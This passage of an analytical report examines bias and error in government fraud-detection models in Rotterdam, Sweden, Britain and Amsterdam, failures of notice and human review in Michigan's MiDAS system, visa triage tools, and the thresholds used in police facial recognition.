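- The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags: 900 out of 9,800, or 9.2%.

An agency could also say that the model is five times better than chance, since 1,000 claims picked at random would contain about 20 errors. Or it could say that the model classifies 90% of claims correctly, although software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98% of them.

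Suppose a model checks claims from 8,000 people in one group and 2,000 in another, and 2% of the claims in each group contain an error. The model wrongly flags 600 correct claims in the larger group and 300 in the smaller one. The false-positive rate is therefore 7.7% in the larger group (600 of 7,840 correct claims) and 15.3% in the smaller one (300 of 1,960). A claimant with a correct claim is twice as likely to face an investigation in the smaller group, even though most of the wrong flags fall on the larger group.

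The same arithmetic applies to other systems that flag people, including police face matching. It requires knowing which group each person belongs to and how many unflagged claims contain errors. Agencies often lack this information, and they can learn the number of unflagged errors only by also checking some claims at random.

### Rotterdam's model and the records behind it

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model to rank them by risk and investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring people each year. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed a later version, which used 315 pieces of information about each person.

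The testers made two copies of the data on which the city had trained the model. The copies were identical except that everyone was a man in the first and a woman in the second. The testers ran both through the model and compared how many people in each scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%. Since nothing else had changed, any difference had to come from that characteristic.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the cut-off. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch, which matters because language is a proxy for ethnicity. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the cut-off as a single Dutch man.

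This shows what the model treated as suspicious, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam refused to release the results of its investigations. The city voluntarily handed over the model, which no other agency the journalists approached had done. The journalists had the training data only because officials had accidentally left it in the code of a web page with charts.

That data also had serious faults. It covered 12,707 past investigations, about half of which had found something illegal, but the city's random checks did so in only about 21% of cases. Many of the non-random investigations had started with an anonymous tip or a sweep through one category of people, such as men in a particular postcode.

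Records of past investigations can teach a model a false pattern. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women make mistakes in their claims. Investigators check 1,000 men at random and find 100 mistakes. They check only 200 women, all after tip-offs, and find 80. The records show mistakes by 10% of the men and 40% of the women, so a model will probably learn to score women higher. Investigators then check more women and find more mistakes among them, which are added to next year's training data. Each new case may be recorded accurately, but the data still exaggerate how often women make mistakes compared with men.

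The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880, yet age influenced the score more than anything else. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, adds that the city's labels did not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. The model also recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on a score.

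Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but it told the journalists that it never ran this code. It said it had run similar tests, which showed that some groups were overrepresented. Officials removed some of the variables and kept using the model. In 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that a variable for low literacy could produce biased results and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The office also found that nobody evaluated whether the city's algorithms worked better than older methods. That same year, the city councillor Richard Moti insisted that neither the model's inputs nor its outputs were biased.

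The city suspended the model later in 2021, after changing its variables four times. Until then, the people running it had designed the tests, seen the results and decided the disparities were tolerable.

They were tolerating them for a fairly small gain. The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. An outside expert called this "essentially random guessing", which is a slight exaggeration. If random checks find something in 21% of cases, a 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%. But about two out of three investigations would still find nothing, and in some investigations officials went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

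### Why fairness measures conflict

Agencies can choose among dozens of definitions of fairness, and a model can pass one while failing another. This can happen even when an agency hasn't chosen a definition to make its model look fair, because some definitions can't be satisfied together when mistakes in claims really are more common in one group.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 100 claims in group A and 200 in group B contain an error. In both groups, the model finds half of the errors and half of its flags are correct. It therefore wrongly flags 50 of the 900 claimants without errors in group A (5.6%) and 100 of the 800 in group B (12.5%), even though it seems fair in that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group.

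To give honest people in both groups the same risk of being flagged, the office could allow no more than 44 wrong flags in group B. If the model still found 100 errors there, 69% of its flags would be right in group B but only 50% in group A, so investigators would have good reason to take a flag in group B more seriously. The office could instead keep precision at 50% in both groups by flagging fewer people in group B, but it would miss more of that group's errors.

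A more accurate model can shrink all of these gaps, but only a perfect one can remove them. If precision is the same in both groups, wrong flags rise in proportion to correct ones, so the group with more errors receives more of both. That group also has fewer members without errors, so a larger share of them is wrongly flagged.

In the first example, 2% of claims in each group contained an error, so this conflict did not arise and the office could not justify the gap mathematically. It is therefore important to know whether error rates really differ between groups, and records of past investigations, like Rotterdam's, are a poor way to find out.

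### Sweden's random sample and its lenient test

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which of them to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam test, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. This test is stronger than Rotterdam's because the random cases show how common mistakes in claims were in each group, regardless of what the model flagged.

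| Groups compared | How much more often the model selected the first group | How much more often it wrongly flagged people who had made no mistake | Whose flags were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | Men's (by a factor of 1.08) |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background (1.20) |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 times | more than 3 times | Without a degree (1.19) |
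| Income below and above the median | 3 times | more than 3 times | Below the median (1.09) |

Women have the clearest grounds for complaint, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was less often right about them. In the other three rows, the measures conflict. For example, flags on parents with a foreign background were more often correct, but an honest parent with a foreign background was still 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as an honest parent without one.

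The risk to any one parent was small, since the model selected about 0.5% of some 978,000 applicants. The journalists estimated the false-positive rates by scaling up from the random sample. The agency refused to release more recent data.

An internal document describes how the agency planned to check the model for equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The model fails only if the share doubles, halves or moves by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could select about 3.5 times as many women as men before the men's share halved.

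If the model fails the first step for a group, the agency compares the group's share of all flags with its share of the correct flags, and allows a difference of up to 10 points. This gives small groups almost no protection. If a group received 9% of the flags and every one of them was wrong, its share of the correct flags would be zero, a difference of nine points, and the model would pass. If a model fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department can decide to use it anyway. The agency would not say how often this had happened.

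When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the first two steps, the model passed. An independent inspectorate had analysed the same data in 2018 and concluded that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected its method. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency's own data protection officer questioned in 2020 whether the system was legal. The official in charge argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human makes the final decision. But parents may wait for their money during the investigation.

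The agency's estimate of fraud depended on another doubtful label. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, without establishing whether the parent had meant to cheat. By this definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. If the agency had set the threshold at four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. The agency used the estimate to justify both the model and the secrecy around it.

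Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, citing the journalists' work in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. In September, Försäkringskassan replied that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the authority then closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

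Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency suspended the model because it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and because it now received absence data from employers. Checking whether a parent was off work is easier to defend than scoring her by her resemblance to other people, although Robodebt shows that data matching can go wrong too.

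Riksrevisionen (2026), Sweden's national audit office, examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, and concluded that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals was not effective. Agencies mostly reacted to events and did little to map the risks beforehand. The government (Regeringen) replied that part of the difficulty was uncertainty about which methods agencies can use to look for ethnic discrimination. It asked the equality ombudsman to help them.

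### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to decide which requests its staff should check for fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, is the department's own assessment of the model's fairness.

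The system sensibly gives staff a mixture of requests that the model flagged as risky and requests from a random control group, without telling them which is which. This makes staff less likely to reject a request just because the model flagged it. The control group also gives the department a benchmark, and the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. The department did not give the underlying rates, so "three times" could mean that 6% of the model's flags were right, compared with 2% in the control group, or 60% compared with 20%.

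To test for fairness, the department calculated how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then rejected the request. If both figures are higher for one group than for another, the department counts this as a "good" outcome, because the model seems to refer more people from the group that commits more fraud. But both figures were higher for Swedish parents with a foreign background, and the honest ones were still 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. The department did not measure the false-positive rate, although it might have been able to estimate it from the control group.

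The model did not do well even on these measures. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to reject requests from non-UK nationals. It also made more referrals for some age groups, and a smaller share of those referrals were right. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. But the department found "minimal concerns" about discrimination and concluded that it was reasonable to keep the model running in the meantime.

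Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment. The department uses answers to its optional equality questions only when at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the people whom the model referred had done so. That is a reasonable statistical rule, but it meant that the department did not know whether the model treated men and women, or different ethnic groups, equally, and missing data is not a good basis for having minimal concerns.

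The department also said that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. This is a strange reading, since the Act's definition of race includes nationality.

An earlier and broader internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public learned of it only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. The charity had earlier complained, in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, that the department told Parliament only that an unpublished fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the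 department promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

DWP still withholds a lot. In 17 fields of its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), the department states only that it has withheld the information under an exemption in freedom of information law. These fields cover the training data, how complete and representative it is, how often the department uses the model and even the model's name, among other things. There is a case for hiding the signals that raise a score, but it is hard to see how knowing whether the training data was representative would help a fraudster.

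The IMA, an outside body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited the department and looked at classified material. IMA (2026) reports that it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is better evidence than the department's word alone, but Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality either, and it still flagged foreign applicants far more often.

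The department therefore designed the test, chose which results to publish and decided that the disparities were acceptable. The financial benefit to weigh against those disparities was small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The usual harm to a wrongly flagged claimant was also small, since half of the flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by no more than about a day. That median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, or how many honest claimants staff rejected.

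### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam comes closest to showing that an agency can test itself honestly. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

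When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over immediately. It later ran the journalists' tests on its own confidential data and sent them the totals. In France, the agency behind a similar benefits score said it had never audited the score for bias.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. These are the results that the journalists published for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

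| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but it makes the gap look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 1.7 times as likely if one counts only people who needed no investigation.

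To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had merited investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The city did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and suspicion, and the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for.

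The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged too many people and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who merited investigation. The excess flags probably came from the training data, in which more than half of the cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why the bias changed direction.

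Some of the gap between the sexes may have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 12% of 800 men, a gap of 22% would appear about one time in eight even if the model treated men and women alike. But the city did not wait for proof of discrimination. Its project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" show that the model was not discriminating, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

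De Koning's team wanted about one more year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias, and that some parties would have been right to criticise him.

The city was able to stop the pilot partly because the team had decided in advance to judge it on bias and performance, and used measures that could show it failing on either. The pilot was also small, and the city could go back to its caseworkers the next day. The city had expected to save €2.4 million a year, so stopping did not leave a large budget shortfall, whereas stopping Robodebt would have. The childcare scandal had also shown politicians what could happen if they continued.

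Most importantly, the team did not make the final decision. The man who did had to defend it before a council whose members could question him in public, which is what Bovens calls a forum. The Amsterdam case is therefore good evidence for letting an agency run its own tests, but weaker evidence for letting the people who built a model decide what to do about the results.

Before the pilot, the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Only the Participation Council, whose 15 members include people on benefits, opposed it. The Participation Council persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the whole experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway,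 and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The city's public record of the project is incomplete, even though the experiment was so open. The register entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still includes more equal treatment among the model's advantages but omits the pilot's findings.

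Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applicants. The city's own tests had found that the caseworkers' screening was biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

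## Human review, notice and appeal

Tests like Amsterdam's count a model's mistakes across thousands of people, but a claimant whom the model wrongly flags needs someone to find the mistake in her own case. Agencies usually cite three safeguards: an official reviews the model's output, the agency notifies the claimant, and she can appeal.

An agency can formally provide human review, notice and appeal without protecting anyone. A reviewer needs time to read the file, information beyond the score, and enough authority to disagree with it. A notice has to reach the claimant and explain the accusation well enough for her to answer it. The appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision and does not gain from it. The safeguards depend on each other, because a claimant who never sees the notice can't appeal, and without appeals the reviewers may never learn that they were wrong.

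### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases until August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", or chains of fixed rules that the agency had written:

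1. It compared employers' wage reports with what a claimant had declared and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post.
3. If she didn't reply in time, it recorded that she had deliberately committed fraud.
4. If she did reply, certain answers produced the same finding, even if she had also indicated that she did not mean to give false information.
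5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money and then had her tax refunds intercepted. If that wasn't enough, the agency took part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Like Robodebt, it made people disprove a debt and treated a failure to respond as evidence against them.

The software's arithmetic created some of the discrepancies. According to an earlier opinion in the same case, vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS spread a claimant's income evenly over each quarter. As in Australia, someone who had worked for only part of the quarter could therefore appear to have hidden wages while on benefits.

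The penalty for fraud was two to four times the overpayment. One plaintiff's notice listed the same wages, $733.45, for each of 13 weeks, which she attributed to averaging. The agency demanded $362 back for each week, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

The penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. As with the Dutch fraud drive, the government had a financial reason not to examine the findings closely.

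### Notices that people didn't see

The agency posted many of its questionnaires to online accounts. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, describes many of these accounts as dormant. Later evidence showed that the agency also emailed some people to tell them to check their accounts. But Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, said the email was generic and gave no sign that the message mattered.

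Cahoo had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a fraud questionnaire to her account in May 2014 and, when she didn't answer, found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her account. That was careless, but an agency that contacts people long after they leave the programme should expect many of them to ignore its messages.

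Mailed notices were not much more reliable. Another plaintiff gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire it had mailed to her old address. She said she learned of the fraud finding when the tax service intercepted her refund. She appealed late and won in 2017. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, the state auditor found that the agency repeatedly sent notices to wrong addresses after earlier letters came back as undeliverable.

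People who did open their notices could still be confused. The agency sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency believed a mistake was intentional. The agency gave the deadline for appeals but didn't mention that people with a good reason could appeal late.

The agency's consultants, CSG, had advised it to make clear that the questionnaire was about fraud, state how much money was at stake and avoid giving people the impression that replying was voluntary. The agency's new form followed none of these recommendations.

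CSG also advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. This would have been better than no review, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which made it easier to agree. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

### What the state found when it looked again

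The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
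| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 93% error rate that news reports and researchers often give for MiDAS comes from a partial review in 2016, which covered about 22,000 fraud findings. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) applies that rate to the whole system and adds that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The agency had used a similar number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld. The final review reversed about 44,000 findings, but some people had more than one.

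People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. This is hard to check. In its interim report on the cases that staff had handled, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages. It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, and in those cases nobody had established whether there was an overpayment.

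The agency reversed fraud findings about half as often when an investigator had been involved, though investigators may have received different kinds of cases. It still reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had played a part (second row of the table).

The court record suggests why. Staff could decide a case themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud if a claimant hadn't replied. The companies that helped build MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge was unpersuaded, because the logic trees dictated the result whether staff or software applied them.

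### What the courts did about MiDAS

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the US Labor Department told her that a fraud finding requires a full investigation and "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his superiors ignored him, according to a 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Geskey also drafted the agency's formal defence of automated decisions.

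In 2017, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review its fraud findings. It later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. This wording is better than a ban on "solely automated" decisions because it concerns the evidence. Read literally, it also stops an official from finding fraud when her only evidence is such a discrepancy.

Cahoo's own case shows how much weight a court may give to formal safeguards. In 2019, the federal appeals court let her pursue a claim that the state had taken people's property without giving them a meaningful chance to respond. But in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the same court granted two agency supervisors immunity. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the agency had sent all of them notices and offered appeals before it took any money. The court held only that no earlier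 case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate, without deciding whether they were.

Claimants did better in the state courts. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. A judge approved it in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The class had about 3,000 members. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least as much as their clients had lost, given the limits on whom they could represent.

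Lack of notice remained an issue at the agency. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reports another settlement, this one with people who said the agency had clawed back their benefits without notice.

### Sorting visa applicants in Britain

Immigration departments often use software to sort cases and leave the decisions to officials. The British Home Office's "streaming tool", dropped in 2020, rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account by the campaigners' barristers, says applicants with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them much more often.

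Like Rotterdam's investigation records, these refusals could not show that the ratings were accurate, because officials who look harder at one group find more flaws in it even if the two groups are alike.

No court ruled on the visa algorithm. The Home Office told Euronews that it did not accept the campaigners' allegations and was already reviewing the process (*UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). It stopped using the algorithm on 7 August and planned to finish a redesign by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*.

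### A British tool that recommends enforcement

The Home Office also uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the tool had been running since 2019–20 and covered about 41,000 people facing possible removal. The government said the tool made caseworkers more efficient by helping them decide which cases to act on first. Critics feared that caseworkers would approve its recommendations without properly checking them.

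In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International says it spent a year requesting information about IPIC before it received documents. The Home Office blacked out parts of these documents. In a separate freedom of information case, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepted similar redactions because disclosure could affect immigration control.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the same regulator that the Home Office was breaking data protection law. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and that the Home Office doesn't tell them enough to challenge how it uses their data. A migrant who doesn't know that software recommended her removal can't ask how carefully the caseworker checked the recommendation.

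### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets its visa triage models approve the eligibility part of simple applications, but says none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. People therefore make the decisions where a mistake would hurt the applicant most. As with the work permit tools, the slow queue remains a problem.

Chinook, the tool missing from Canada's AI register, gathers information from the immigration department's case system onto one screen so that officers can process applications faster. The department, IRCC, says in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that Chinook uses no AI and that an officer makes the final decision.

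In a 2022 briefing, IRCC said that Chinook can alert officers to trends or to "a particular factor of concern", and that a sample study in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%. If that means more applications in the same working day, an officer who used to spend 20 minutes on each would now spend about 15 to 17. IRCC attributes the gain at least partly to less waiting for slow computer systems, so officers may think about each file for as long as before. The figure doesn't show whether they do, because it doesn't separate reading time from loading time.

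Applicants have had little success in court with arguments about Chinook. In *Haghshenas*, a man argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that the judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. In a later case, *Mehrara*, the court considered a 1,105-page affidavit about the tool, according to the immigration lawyers' group CILA. The court found the refusals unreasonable, but for reasons unrelated to Chinook.

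Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* concludes that speculation about how an officer used software is not enough to win a challenge, and suggests that the courts may be starting to require "clear evidence". Judges can't overturn decisions on a hunch, but the department holds most of the evidence about how its officers work. The test would be fairer if the department had to disclose which alerts an officer saw and how long the file was open.

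Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, sees a coherent principle emerging in the Federal Court that AI may assist officials but not replace human judgement. But an officer's signature on a decision doesn't show whether AI assisted the officer's judgement or replaced it. Homeland Security's argument that its tools only support a human decision has the same weakness.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

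*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies require.

The first kind of policy is the easiest to evade, since an agency only has to add someone to click "approve". But giving officials real discretion may not help much either. Studies of automation bias find that people, including experts, follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. In one evaluation, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

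People also override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

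Explanations may not help reviewers in the way policymakers often hope. Green cites studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong advice.

His second, political argument is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, because people assume the reviewer will catch mistakes. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called the output only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, an agency can also blame the caseworker, who neither chose nor designed the tool.

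Green finds the same problem in *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then defendants need a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

Green would therefore make agencies justify a tool before using it, with evidence that the proposed human review works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. The public would see this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

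### Conditions under which review works

The best reply to Green is that his evidence describes how agencies usually arrange review, and they can do it better. He accepts that some improvement is likely. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. The British benefits department applies a similar idea to the preliminary decision by hiding which claims its model flagged, so staff have to judge the claim itself.

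Michigan offers some support for both sides. The agency that made the fraud findings later reversed most of them, so its staff could recognize the mistakes. By then, they could contact claimants and consider late replies, the Labor Department had disallowed wage averaging, and politicians wanted the errors found. Green could fairly reply that the tool was so bad that the agency needed to switch it off rather than supervise it more closely.

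Human review is a more credible safeguard for factual claims than for risk scores, provided that the official has to establish the facts before deciding. If the software is wrong about whether someone worked in a particular week, an official who obtains the payslip can correct it with confidence. An official reviewing a prediction that someone will abscond has no such record to check, so she can only compare the model's guess with her own. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions of this kind.

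### How to recognize review in name only

An agency can use its own records to check whether its reviewers are really reviewing, for example by measuring the override rate, which is how often officials depart from the software's output. Some regulators warn that if officials almost always agree with the software, the decision may count as fully automated. But a low rate can also mean that the software is accurate, so the agency should compare it with an independent estimate of errors. If a careful recheck of a random sample finds that 10% of flags are wrong, but officials override only 1%, they are missing at least nine in ten of the mistakes. A high rate can also be a problem, as the American judges showed, so the agency should check whether the overrides were right and whom they harmed.

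A short review time per case is harder to explain away. If ten officials each spend six hours a day reviewing flagged claims, and together they review 1,200 a day, they average three minutes per claim. An outsider can often calculate this from staffing and caseload figures. System logs can reveal more. In one Michigan case, the agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the changes were marked "batch" in the log, the label for automatic processing. They took several seconds in total and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

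The success rate of appeals shows how often decisions are overturned when someone else reviews them. Michigan's auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, while 62,784 went unchallenged. The state later reversed about 70% of the unchallenged findings, so a lack of appeals is poor evidence that people accepted the decisions. Agencies should therefore publish the number of appeals alongside the success rate, and the number of notices that were undelivered or unopened.

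## Setting rules for police facial recognition

Most people whose faces a police camera scans in the street never find out, unlike benefit claimants accused of fraud, who can expect a letter. People who don't know they were scanned can't complain or appeal, so they depend on rules that the police follow beforehand. In England and Wales, Parliament has never passed a law specifically about facial recognition. Police forces use it under general human rights, equality and data protection law, and have largely written the detailed rules themselves.

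### Live and retrospective matching

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in an image and converts them into numbers. It compares two faces by calculating a similarity score from these numbers and reports a possible match only if the score reaches a threshold.

In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or a post film everyone who passes. The software compares each face with a watchlist of pictures of people the police are looking for. An officer looks at each possible match and decides whether colleagues should stop the person. In retrospective facial recognition, police start with a still image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and search stored photographs for similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures of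 people in custody.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold might change the results like this:

| Threshold | People on the watchlist found | People wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Low | 46 | 200 | 19% |

Going from medium to low finds six more wanted people but also wrongly flags 180 more people. As with fraud models, there are many wrong matches when the people sought are rare. A longer watchlist also produces more wrong matches, since the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

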